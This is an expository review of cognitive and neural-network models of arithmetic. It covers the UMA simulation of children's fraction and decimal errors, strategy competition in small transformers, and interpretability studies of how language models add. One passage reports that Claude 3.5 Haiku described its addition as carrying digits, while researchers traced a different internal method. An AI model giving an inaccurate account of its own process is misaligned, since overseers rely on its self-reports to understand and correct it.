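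The study also helps to separate the effects of practice and difficulty. UMA multiplied fractions more accurately when their denominators were unequal (66%) than when they were equal (55%), as children did (58% and 37%). The procedure is the same in both cases, so the difference in UMA's accuracy must come from practice. The textbook also has more addition and subtraction problems with unequal denominators, but UMA was less accurate on these (55%) than on those with equal denominators (71%), because they require an extra step that can go wrong.

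Some right answers came from the wrong procedure. A pupil who treats division like multiplication divides the numerators and denominators separately. This works on 3/5 ÷ 1/5, giving 3/1, but on 4/5 ÷ 3/5 it leaves the pupil with 4 ÷ 3. UMA solved the first problem 42% of the time and the second 16% of the time, compared with 36% and 20% for children.

### Decimals

In *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic*, Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler gave 92 sixth and eighth graders 12 decimal problems. UMA got 74% of these problems right, compared with 64% for the children. It again produced the children's most common wrong answer to every problem, and 61% of their errors overall. UMA's error frequencies had a correlation of .88 with the children's.

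UMA was more accurate at adding two decimals than at adding a decimal and a whole number (88% and 74%), but less accurate at multiplying two decimals than at multiplying a decimal and a whole number (57% and 79%). The children's results followed the same pattern, which matches how often textbooks include each type of problem. UMA was also better at adding decimals than at multiplying them, despite practising multiplication more, because multiplication has more steps that can go wrong.

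The remaining 39% of the children's errors include some that look like overgeneralisations. For 2.4 × 1.2, for instance, 5% of children answered 2.8. Braithwaite and Siegler's earlier paper, *Testing a Unified Model of Arithmetic* (2022), explains that children can get this answer by multiplying column by column, the way they would add. UMA never does this because it has no such mal-rule. The theory may therefore explain more errors than the program can produce, but it is hard to say how many more until the theory specifies which mal-rules children form.

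### Patterns of strategy use

Varying g and d produced several kinds of simulated pupil. Those who consistently used correct strategies usually had fairly high values of both. Those who used the addition strategy for nearly everything had high g but lower d, so they relied on experience but learned too little from their errors. Pupils with low g used a variable mixture of strategies.

| Pattern | Fractions: children | Fractions: UMA | Decimals: children | Decimals: UMA |
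| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct strategies | 31% | 15% | 47% | 69% |
| Mostly the addition strategy | 25% | 12% | 25% | 13% |
| Mostly the multiplication strategy | 12% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Variable strategies | 22% | 61% | 21% | 16% |
| None of these | 10% | 4% | 3% | 0% |

All four patterns appear, but their frequencies don't match children's well. The simulated pupils are much too erratic with fractions and too often correct with decimals. FARRA had matched children's patterns in fractions more closely with different parameter values, so some of this misfit comes from using one set of values for everything.

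These patterns cover 97% of children in decimals, but this is also weak evidence for the model, because almost any child would fit one of them. Under the researchers' definitions, a child who uses either the addition or the multiplication strategy on each of the 12 problems fits a pattern unless they choose the wrong strategy for all six problems of one operation and at least four of the other. The frequencies of the patterns are a better test of the model.

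### From early skills to later ones

Children who are good at simple addition tend to be better at fractions later. In the fourth study, UMA's first-grade addition scores explained 28% of the variation in its sixth-grade fraction scores, but only 4% once Braithwaite and Siegler controlled for the model's parameters. They cite a 2013 study of children in which third-grade addition explained 9% of the variation in fourth-grade fraction arithmetic, and 1% after controls for other abilities and number knowledge.

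Some of UMA's remaining effect is causal. If a simulated pupil multiplies two fractions by the right procedure but retrieves 5×4=25, the answer is wrong, so the procedure gains less strength than it should, or loses some. But most of the correlation comes from parameters that affect every kind of arithmetic. If children resemble these simulated pupils, extra practice in addition would improve their fraction arithmetic less than the correlation suggests. However, the simulations kept each pupil's parameters constant for six years, which makes a strong correlation likely.

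### How much did the theory predict?

Fractions are the weakest test of unification, because UMA's fraction rules are nearly the same as those of FARRA, which was built to explain known findings about fractions. FARRA's two sources of error also changed during its development. Braithwaite and Siegler's *A Cognitive Model of Fraction Arithmetic* (2016) named them as overgeneralisation and "repair", and omission later replaced repair. FARRA did lead to some new predictions, including the four patterns of strategy use that Braithwaite, Leib and colleagues (2019) tested in *Individual differences in fraction arithmetic learning*.

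Extending UMA to whole numbers required adding a memory for answers, rules for counting and repeated addition, and a parameter for initial counting skill. The findings in that study were also well known. UMA reproduces both these findings and the ones on fractions with one program, but it did not predict them.

The decimal study provides the best evidence. Before UMA simulated any decimal arithmetic, Braithwaite and colleagues used FARRA's assumptions to predict that most decimal errors would come from strategies that suit another operation or kind of number, and 70% did. They also predicted that accuracy would follow textbook frequencies. Earlier data had already suggested this, but the new problems ruled out the possibility that the rarer types were harder only because they required more single-digit calculations. UMA simulated the same children's answers afterwards, so its close fit to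 them is not a second successful prediction.

UMA has no understanding of numbers, so it can answer 0.415 + 52 with 0.467, although the sum must be more than 52. It gives this answer 24% of the time, and 28% of the children gave it too. Children rarely seem to use such understanding while calculating. In the decimal study, they mentioned it on only 6% of the calculation problems. Leaving it out may therefore do little harm to a model of written calculation, but without it UMA cannot estimate, solve word problems or discover the shortcut for 18+16−16. UMA also cannot do long division, and it does not predict solution times.

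### Later work

The 2024 version is the latest listed in Braithwaite's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to May 2026. Other recent work has tested or extended parts of the theory. *Parameterizing Individual Differences in Fraction and Decimal Arithmetic* (Braithwaite and Rafferty, 2025) used a simpler mathematical model to measure three influences on the strategy choices of 120 fifth to ninth graders: a general bias towards one strategy, the effect of relevant features of a problem and the effect of irrelevant ones. All three varied substantially between children, and they related differently to the children's other abilities. This supports the idea that children differ in how they choose strategies, but it does not show that differences in g and d are the cause.

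There is also new support for the role of textbooks. Babari and colleagues (2026) replicated the finding that children pick up misleading associations from the mixture of fraction problems they practise, according to FORRT's *Children learn spurious associations in their math textbooks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

Université Grenoble Alpes' *MA+3* (2025) describes a project to adapt UMA to alphabet arithmetic and help settle whether practice replaces counting or speeds it up. The researchers will need to add solution times to UMA, because practice currently makes its counting more accurate but not faster.

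### What the modellers wrote in

Braithwaite and Siegler supplied all the correct procedures and mal-rules, and the problem features that UMA can learn from. They also decided when each procedure becomes available, usually when the textbook first requires it. The one exception is that UMA can work on numerators and denominators separately from its first fraction problem onward, because children make that error before anyone teaches them to multiply fractions. The practice problems also came from outside the model.

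UMA used these to produce the frequency of each error, the differences in difficulty between types of problem, the shift from counting to retrieval and the different kinds of pupil. It also produced wrong answers, such as 7.2, by combining mal-rules in ways that nobody had specified. The mal-rules are still supplied as a list, although four are enough for decimals. Braithwaite and Siegler hope that a future version will generate them automatically. UMA does not discover correct strategies either. Every simulated pupil has access to the same ones, so pupils can differ only in how often they use each strategy and how well they carry it out.

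## Small neural networks: strategies that compete and cooperate during training

Nobody has to write rules for a neural network, so unlike UMA, it might learn the strategies themselves from practice. Whether it does depends on how much the modeller builds around the network.

### Finger-counting with a network as the memory

Rahman and Shrager's Small Math Model of 2025 keeps the plan of the 1984 addition simulation but stores its memories in a neural network. Each input is two numbers from 1 to 5 with an operator between them, either a plus sign or an arrow that means "count up". The right answer to 3+4 is 7, but for 3→4 it is 5, the next number in the count.

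The network represents each number as a list of values, called an *embedding*, which training adjusts. A gate then sets how much influence each number has. The gate learns to emphasise the second number on counting problems, where it is the current place in the count, and both numbers on addition problems.

The output is a probability for each possible answer, and the model measures its confidence by the *entropy* of these probabilities:

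H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out. If five answers have a probability of 20% each, the entropy is 2.3 bits. If one answer has 90% and the other four have 2.5% each, the entropy is 0.67 bits, so the model is much more confident. The original simulation compared the strength of a single retrieved answer with its confidence criterion, whereas entropy depends on all the answers. Neither measure detects errors, because a network can be just as confident in a wrong answer as in the right one.

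When confidence in a sum is too low, the model counts on its fingers, using what the same network has learned about counting to produce each step. If confidence in a step is too low, a simulated parent supplies the next number. The network is then trained on the result of the count, so a model that counts badly learns wrong sums.

Rahman and Shrager trained the model on counting from the start and introduced addition at different points. Addition accuracy stays flat at first, then climbs quickly, while finger-counting rises to a peak. After a second, brief plateau, accuracy rises gradually to nearly 100%, and finger-counting falls to zero with several smaller peaks on the way. If addition starts too early, poor counting interferes with it, but further training soon overcomes this.

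Siegler and Shrager had to write an initial bias towards wrong answers into their model. This model improves on theirs in that the network develops the bias through its own practice in counting. Early in training, the network often answers 3+4 with 5, because 5 follows 3 and 4 in the count, or with near misses such as 6 and 8, because of mistakes in finger-counting.

Finger-counting disappears completely from the model, which is less realistic, since even college students still count or decompose to solve some single-digit problems. Rahman and Shrager built both strategies, recall and finger-counting, into the model, along with the rule that makes it fall back on finger-counting. They plan to add strategy discovery later.

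### Using the prompt or using the weights

*Transformers*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, start training with no strategies. A transformer reads a sequence of items and predicts the next one. Its *attention heads* let each position in the sequence use information from earlier positions. Researchers can train a small transformer on a task with more than one solution and see which solutions develop.

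Much of this research concerns two ways a network can answer. In *in-context learning*, it uses examples in its current input, the prompt, without any change to its weights. In *in-weights learning*, it uses associations stored in its weights during training. Suppose training always paired pictures of cats with the label 7, but the prompt pairs a cat with the label 3. If the next picture is a cat, a network using in-context learning answers 3, and one using in-weights learning answers 7.

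Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers with two layers of attention heads on a task that can be solved in two ways. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third, the query, which the network has to label. There are 12,800 characters, with 20 drawings of each. One of the two labelled characters is always the same as the query, usually in a different drawing, and every character keeps its label throughout training. The network can therefore find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, or remember the label from earlier in training.

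During training these methods give the same answer, so Singh and colleagues used four tests to separate them:

| Test | What the prompt contains | What the test detects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-context | The matching character, with an arbitrary label in place of its usual one | Copying the label of the matching character |
| In-weights | Neither the query's character nor its label | Remembering the label unaided |
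| Hybrid | The right label, but next to a different character | Remembering which of the labels in the prompt is right |
| Flip | Both characters, with their labels swapped | Whether copying or remembering prevails |

In-context learning appeared early and later disappeared, and the network settled on a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning*. If training has taught the network that a character's label is 24, it answers 24 when that label appears anywhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong character. The network never scored much above chance on pure in-weights learning. In-context learning and the hybrid were both present from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, while the balance between them shifted.

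### Shared parts

Copying the matching character's label takes two steps. Heads in the first layer pass information about each character to the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer then find the label whose information matches the query and copy that label to the output. In the hybrid strategy, the second layer still finds and copies a label, but the first-layer heads attend to the current position instead of the previous one. Singh and colleagues think that each label then carries information about the character it usually belongs to, though they could not check this directly.

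To test whether the two strategies share the second layer, the researchers took copies of the network saved throughout training and replaced each copy's second layer with the one from the end of training. This hardly changed the copies' behaviour, except in those from the very start. Copies from the middle of training still used in-context learning. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through training, the balance between the strategies stopped changing. The switch from one strategy to the other therefore takes place in the first layer.

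Sharing a layer with the hybrid strategy helps in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues gave the characters new labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network learned very slowly. It learned much faster when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training and used the hybrid strategy.

That second layer might have retained something from its own network's earlier period of in-context learning. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on sequences that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and used that network's second layer instead. This layer still helped if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences, but not if they took it earlier or later.

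The strategies also compete. When a network trained only on the hybrid strategy was switched to ordinary sequences, in-context learning appeared briefly if the switch came early and not at all if it came late. In Siegler's simulations, counting develops first and supplies the answers that retrieval needs, whereas in these transformers the slower hybrid strategy supplies a part that lets in-context learning appear first.

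#### A model of the race

Singh and colleagues summarise this in a small mathematical model. Training reduces the quantity

loss = (in-context error + μ) × hybrid error + α × overlap

where the overlap is large if the first-layer parts of both strategies are strong at once. Because the model multiplies the two errors, learning either strategy reduces the loss. The number μ is a handicap for in-context learning. If both errors start at 1 and μ is .1, the loss starts at 1.1, ignoring overlap. Learning only the in-context strategy brings it down to .1, and learning only the hybrid strategy brings it to zero. The hybrid has more values to learn, so it takes longer. In-context learning therefore wins at first, and the hybrid wins in the end.

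The model implies that in-context learning should last if μ is zero, since it is faster and would then be just as good. Singh and colleagues reasoned that the handicap comes from having to match two different drawings of the same character. When they made the matching character in the prompt an identical copy of the query, in-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. This is stronger evidence for the model than its fit to the original curves, because the researchers used the model to choose a change in the data that then had the expected effect.

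### Weighing fit against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain the same rise and fall without looking inside the network. They use *rational analysis*, which explains behaviour as the best possible adaptation to a task under given constraints. John Anderson introduced this approach to psychology, and it also underlies the argument that ACT-R's memory equations keep available the memories a person is likely to need.

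One of their three tasks involves urns of coloured balls. The network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the colour of the next ball. During training, the draws come from a fixed set of urns, and the number of urns is the *task diversity*. Wurgaft and colleagues define two ideal ways to predict:

- The *memorising predictor* knows the proportions in every training urn. It works out how likely each urn is to have produced the draws so far, and averages the urns' proportions accordingly.
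- The *generalising predictor* knows nothing about particular urns. It adds one to the count of each colour and predicts in proportion to the results, so after t draws with K possible colours, the probability of a colour is (its count + 1) ÷ (t + K).

Suppose that there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and that all the other balls are blue:

| Draws so far | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
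| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 red | 89% red | 80% red |
| 5 red, 5 blue | 24% red | 50% red |

Three red balls almost certainly come from the first urn, and the memorising predictor's estimate is already close to the true 90%. Ten evenly split draws probably come from a new urn. The memorising predictor cannot account for new urns, so it treats the draws as an unusual sample from the second urn, while the generalising predictor gives a sensible answer.

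According to Wurgaft and colleagues, a trained network behaves like a weighted average of the two:

prediction = w × memorising prediction + (1 − w) × generalising prediction

w = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η))

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers estimated these by writing each predictor as a program, compressing it together with any data it needed, and measuring the compressed size. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the urns, so its complexity grows with task diversity. The other three, α, β and γ, come from fitting the formula to the network.

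The first term of η is the evidence in favour of memorising, which grows with training but ever more slowly. The second term is a penalty for complexity, which stays the same. With invented values of .5 for α, 1 for γ, .1 for ΔL and 10 for the whole penalty, η is .1√N − 10. After five red and five blue balls, the network then predicts as follows:

| Training steps | η | Weight on memorising | Predicted chance of red |
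| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% | 37% |
| 22,500 | 5 | 99.3% | 24% |

The network generalises first because the generalising predictor is simpler, and memorises later because memorising fits the training tasks better. If adding urns doubled the penalty to 20, the changeover would come at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. It would come even later if ΔL also shrank, which tends to happen when there are so many urns that the two predictors give similar answers.

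#### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and kept the other 20% to test the formula. Besides the urns, they used a classification task and *linear regression*, in which the network infers from examples how an output depends on several inputs. Across many versions of these experiments, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the network's answers in regression and matched 92% of its answers in classification. For the urns, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the network's was .97.

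A mixture of two flexible predictors might fit many networks if researchers could choose a new weight for every condition. An earlier method chose weights this way and would have needed over 900 fitted numbers for many of these data sets, where the formula uses three. The formula is therefore useful mostly because it explains how the weight changes. It also correctly predicted that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than task diversity, although the two longest training runs departed from the predicted curve.

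The formula does not apply at the beginning of training, when it would imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it only on sequences from the training tasks. Compressed file size is a rough guide to what is difficult for a transformer. Wider networks memorised more, and the formula matched this only when β was fitted to a smaller value. The formula does not predict β from the network's width.

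### Circuits, races and capacity

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, published in April, connect ideal predictors of this kind with the parts of a network that carry them out. Their two-layer transformers read sequences of symbols from *Markov chains*, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. A network can learn from how often each symbol occurs or from which symbol follows which. After A B A B A, the first kind of information slightly favours another A, while the second points to B. Combined with generalising and memorising, this gives four strategies:

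| | Uses how often each symbol occurs | Uses which symbol follows which |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalising | Predicts each symbol by its share of the sequence | Predicts the symbols that have followed the current one so far |
| Memorising | Identifies a training chain by these shares, then uses its stored probabilities | Identifies a training chain by these pairs, then uses its stored probabilities |

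Earlier research had identified all four strategies from the behaviour of such networks, and Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each. The better generalising strategy uses an induction circuit like the one in Singh and colleagues' networks. The better memorising strategy compresses the whole sequence into a summary, the *task vector*, which a later part of the network uses to select which chain's probabilities to apply. When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with a second sequence's, the network's predictions followed the second sequence's chain. This suggests that "memorising" describes a process inside the network as well as the answers it produces.

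The course of training depends on the number of chains. All the networks begin with the simplest strategy, predicting from how often each symbol appears. With fewer than about 94 chains, they go straight on to memorising. With more, they first learn to generalise from pairs of symbols and start to memorise later. Above about 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect them never to memorise, however long training lasts, because the network cannot store and retrieve so many. They estimated this limit by extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

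The lower threshold results from a race between generalising and memorising. The generalising circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the generalising circuit without changing the network's design, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network information about which chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose tenfold.

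Near the threshold, the strategy a network learns depends on chance. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starting weights. Some soon learned to generalise from pairs, and others had still not done so when training ended. A formula that depends only on training time and task diversity, like the one Wurgaft and colleagues use, gives the same prediction for all 64. It may describe the usual course of training very well but fail to predict what an individual network does when two strategies are closely matched.

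### Predicting the order without fitting

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, October 2026) returns to the urn task and uses the data alone, with no fitted parameters, to derive when each strategy should appear. It compares how many quantities a learner has to estimate for each strategy. Memorising D urns with K colours requires estimating about D × K proportions. The in-context rule turns K counts into K probabilities, which requires estimating about K² quantities, regardless of the number of urns.

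With 32 colours and 512 urns, memorising requires 16,384 quantities and the in-context rule requires 1,024. Doubling the number of urns doubles the quantities for memorising but doesn't change the number for the in-context rule. With many urns, a learner can therefore acquire the in-context rule from much less data than it needs for memorising. Memorising begins once the number of training draws exceeds D × K. The transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained followed both predictions closely.

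They conclude that in-context learning must eventually give way as the training data grow, unless something limits the network's size or its training. The storage limit in Gibson and colleagues' networks is one such constraint. The data needed for memorising grow in proportion to the number of urns, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time grows faster. The results are compatible because the first concerns how much data a well-tuned network needs, and the second concerns how long a particular training procedure takes.

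Task diversity has a similar effect in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026). The error on new tasks rises over the course of training when there are 10 training tasks, but falls steadily when there are 100.

### Generalising as unfinished memorising

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, November 2026) challenged the idea that this rise and fall requires competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon studied *kernel machines*, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity and cannot develop circuits. On in-context linear regression, kernel machines also generalise first and memorise later.

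Turnbull and Simon's explanation is that the two solutions largely overlap. They write the memorising solution as a sum of terms, which the network learns in order from simple to complicated. The first terms give the average of the training tasks, the next bring the network close to the generalising solution, and the rest pull its answers towards the particular tasks in the training set. On this view, a network that generalises has learned only the earlier terms of the memorising solution.

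The complicated terms reflect how far the training tasks depart from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Turnbull and Simon therefore trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With an ordinary set, the transformer generalised and then memorised. With 30% of the usual excess kurtosis it memorised later, and with none it kept generalising throughout training. All the sets had the same number of tasks, so task diversity doesn't fully explain the differences. A simpler network with fixed features generalised from only four carefully chosen tasks, and had not begun to memorise them after a billion training samples.

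This weakens any argument for competing circuits based only on generalisation appearing and then disappearing. It does not weaken the evidence from Singh and colleagues or Gibson and colleagues, who found different parts of the network at work and changed the outcome by intervening on them. Turnbull and Simon's theory also covers only linear regression. Networks may learn separate strategies on some tasks and, on others, pass through stages of a single solution that an observer would count as two strategies.

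### Candidates named in advance

These transformers developed their strategies during training, but the researchers needed a list of candidates to recognise those strategies. Singh and colleagues had a test for each strategy they looked for. Wurgaft and colleagues, Cagnetta and Christensen, and Turnbull and Simon each compared their networks with exact formulas for two solutions, and Gibson and colleagues used formulas for four.

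The choice of which strategies to test for affects what researchers can find. If Singh and colleagues had tested only for in-context learning and pure in-weights learning, they would have seen the network lose the first without gaining the second, and would not have identified the hybrid strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their two predictors would not be enough for Markov chains, where their formula would also have to account for the kind of information a network uses.

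Siegler's simulations before SCADS could use only the strategies their builders supplied, but a transformer can use one that nobody has thought of. If the researchers' list of strategies is incomplete, the only sign may be that their formulas fit the transformer's answers badly.

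## Arithmetic in language models: a list of heuristics and its origin in training

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, yet it can complete "226 − 68 =" with 158 in a single step. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched four such models for the parts responsible. They found thousands of simple pattern detectors, sorted them into types and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". Their list is like those psychologists have made of children's strategies, and later work has begun to investigate where the heuristics come from.

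### From a whole network to 3,200 neurons

The four models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, are transformers that anyone can download. They take in and produce text in units called *tokens*. In Llama3-8B, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model produces an answer such as 158 in one step rather than digit by digit.

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), which processes the information at one position at a time. The MLP consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each becomes active when its input contains a certain pattern, and then raises or lowers the *logits*, the scores that the model converts into a probability for each possible next token.

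To find which components contribute to the answer, Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". They then repeated the first run but replaced one component's output with its output from the second. The component contributes if this makes the first answer, 158, less likely or the second answer, 38, more likely. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. When the researchers held all other components at their average activity, the right answer's logit, relative to the highest logit, kept 96% of its value on their scale.

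The same method works on single neurons. For each of the four operations, about 1.5% of the neurons in 16 layers (200 per layer) were enough to produce correct answers.

### Types of heuristic

By looking at which problems activated these 3,200 neurons, Nikankin and colleagues arrived at five types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | A number or the result lies between two limits | The result is between 150 and 180 |
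| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | The first number is even |
| Pattern | The digits match a template | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron favours 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of a few unrelated values | 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to both numbers usually make suitable answers more likely directly, while those that respond to only one often pass information to later layers instead.

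A program then matched neurons to heuristics. For a heuristic that applied to k problems, it found the k problems on which each neuron was most active or, for neurons that directly promote particular answers, contributed most to the right answer. If these problems overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic applied to, the program classified the neuron under that heuristic. It classified 91% of the neurons, some under several heuristics.

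The 60% threshold is much stricter for narrow heuristics than for broad ones. About half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on the first number would still overlap by about 50% with a heuristic for even first numbers. It would overlap far less with a heuristic for a narrow range of results.

### Several heuristics, one answer

No single heuristic determines the answer to 36+59. Four invented neurons, all of kinds on the list, show how a combination can:

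| Possible answer | Between 80 and 110 | Between 90 and 100 | Odd | Multiple of 5 | Matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 90 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| 93 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| 94 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 105 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Only 95 matches all four. If each match adds 3 to an answer's logit, 95 is at least e³ (about 20) times as likely as any other number. Without the neuron for odd results, 90, 95 and 100 would tie.

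A real model has many more overlapping heuristics, so it depends less on each one. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. They also switched off, for each problem, the neurons whose heuristics applied to its numbers. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other heuristics. This result is the best evidence for the classification, because the labels predicted which neurons the model needed for a particular problem.

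The list is less useful for predicting mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems that matched too few heuristics, but the 50 problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than the 50 it got right. On the problems it got wrong, these neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. Predicting an error therefore requires knowing how strong each heuristic is, as well as its description.

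### Watching the heuristics form

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training. Nikankin and colleagues examined these *checkpoints* every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons already present rose gradually. Each checkpoint also had heuristics that later disappeared, but the lasting ones accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the model is unlikely to have relied mainly on a different method during this period.

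This begins a generative account, because it shows when the heuristics develop and that they do not replace another mechanism after step 23,000. But that was the earliest checkpoint at which Pythia was good at arithmetic, so the analysis misses the period when the ability first formed. It also covers only one training run. Because the researchers did not vary the training data or the network, they could not determine why a neuron comes to detect even numbers or results from 150 to 180, when many other patterns would also narrow down the answer.

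### Numbers on dials

A shorter description might make some of these patterns less arbitrary. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number a by nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning these circles like the hands of a clock. On 36+59, the turns are:

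| Numbers per full turn | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Combined position | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest dial, so a slightly noisy reading gives a range, such as 90 to 100. The smaller dials then identify 95 within that range. On this view, range and modulo heuristics both come from reading the same few dials.

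Experiments on GPT-J support much of this. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's internal representation of a number with values calculated from the helix, and those values worked almost as well for addition as the original. They also described the activity of 4,587 important neurons with one formula, a sum of waves with the four periods, which preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance.

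The formula is shorter than a list of heuristics, but it has 27 fitted numbers for each neuron, about 124,000 in all. Its central step is to combine the circular representations of a and b into one for a+b. The model could do this with the identity cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the part of the model that carries out this calculation. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

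### A rough total and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trace how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They describe two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

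The second path uses what Lindsey and colleagues call *lookup table* features, which resemble a memorised addition table for single digits. The model also uses one of these features, for 6+9, outside arithmetic problems. For example, to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it can add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and it predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9+9, the prediction changed to 1998.

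A simple neuron that receives two numbers separately cannot be active for every pair that adds up to 95 and inactive for all other pairs. It adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total is above zero. If it is active for both 36+59 and 40+55, the four contributions together are above zero, so it must also be active for 36+55 or 40+59, which add up to 91 and 99. A network of such neurons therefore needs intermediate steps. The neurons in Llama models are less restricted because they multiply two such totals, but some of the heuristics on the list may still exist because the network cannot detect the exact answer in one step.

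When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children's reports helped Siegler separate their strategies, but Claude's reply describes the textbook method, not the one Lindsey and colleagues traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to do it. Their evidence is also limited, because they traced a simplified replacement for the model, though they checked the main steps in the original. They report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

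A third description is that different neurons handle different digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one test, they gave the model 347+231, which is 578, but replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261+512, which is 773. The model answered 573. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements changed only the intended digit on 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The groups affect particular digits but are not fully independent. They are also large, with about 60% of the neurons in an average layer belonging to at least one group.

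### How the descriptions fit together

These studies seem to describe the same mechanism in different terms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether it is even. The last-digit and tens-digit neurons match features that Anthropic found in Claude. Much of the parallel-path account can therefore be restated as a list of neurons like the one Nikankin and colleagues give.

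*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) connects neurons to the helix by examining how Llama-3.1-8B calculates with things that repeat, such as months. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 in base ten to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although it could in principle add on a dial of 12. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to dials of particular periods. That is far fewer than 3,200, but they cover only this addition step in one model.

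The heuristics also seem fairly general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied Nikankin and colleagues' classification to three Llama models, using problems written in symbols, words and computer code. The neurons involved in all three forms mostly kept the same heuristics, although agreement was lower for division.

It is still unclear whether the models follow an algorithm, because the clock account is missing a step and a network could combine the dials through many small approximations that only resemble trigonometry. The dials' periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 are more useful for explaining where the heuristics come from, because researchers can investigate why training produces those periods.

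### Why 2, 5 and 10?

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to explaining this. The periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in the embeddings of every language model the researchers examined. They also appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often. But a network may be unable to use a periodic pattern in the embeddings if other variation hides it, so the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding.

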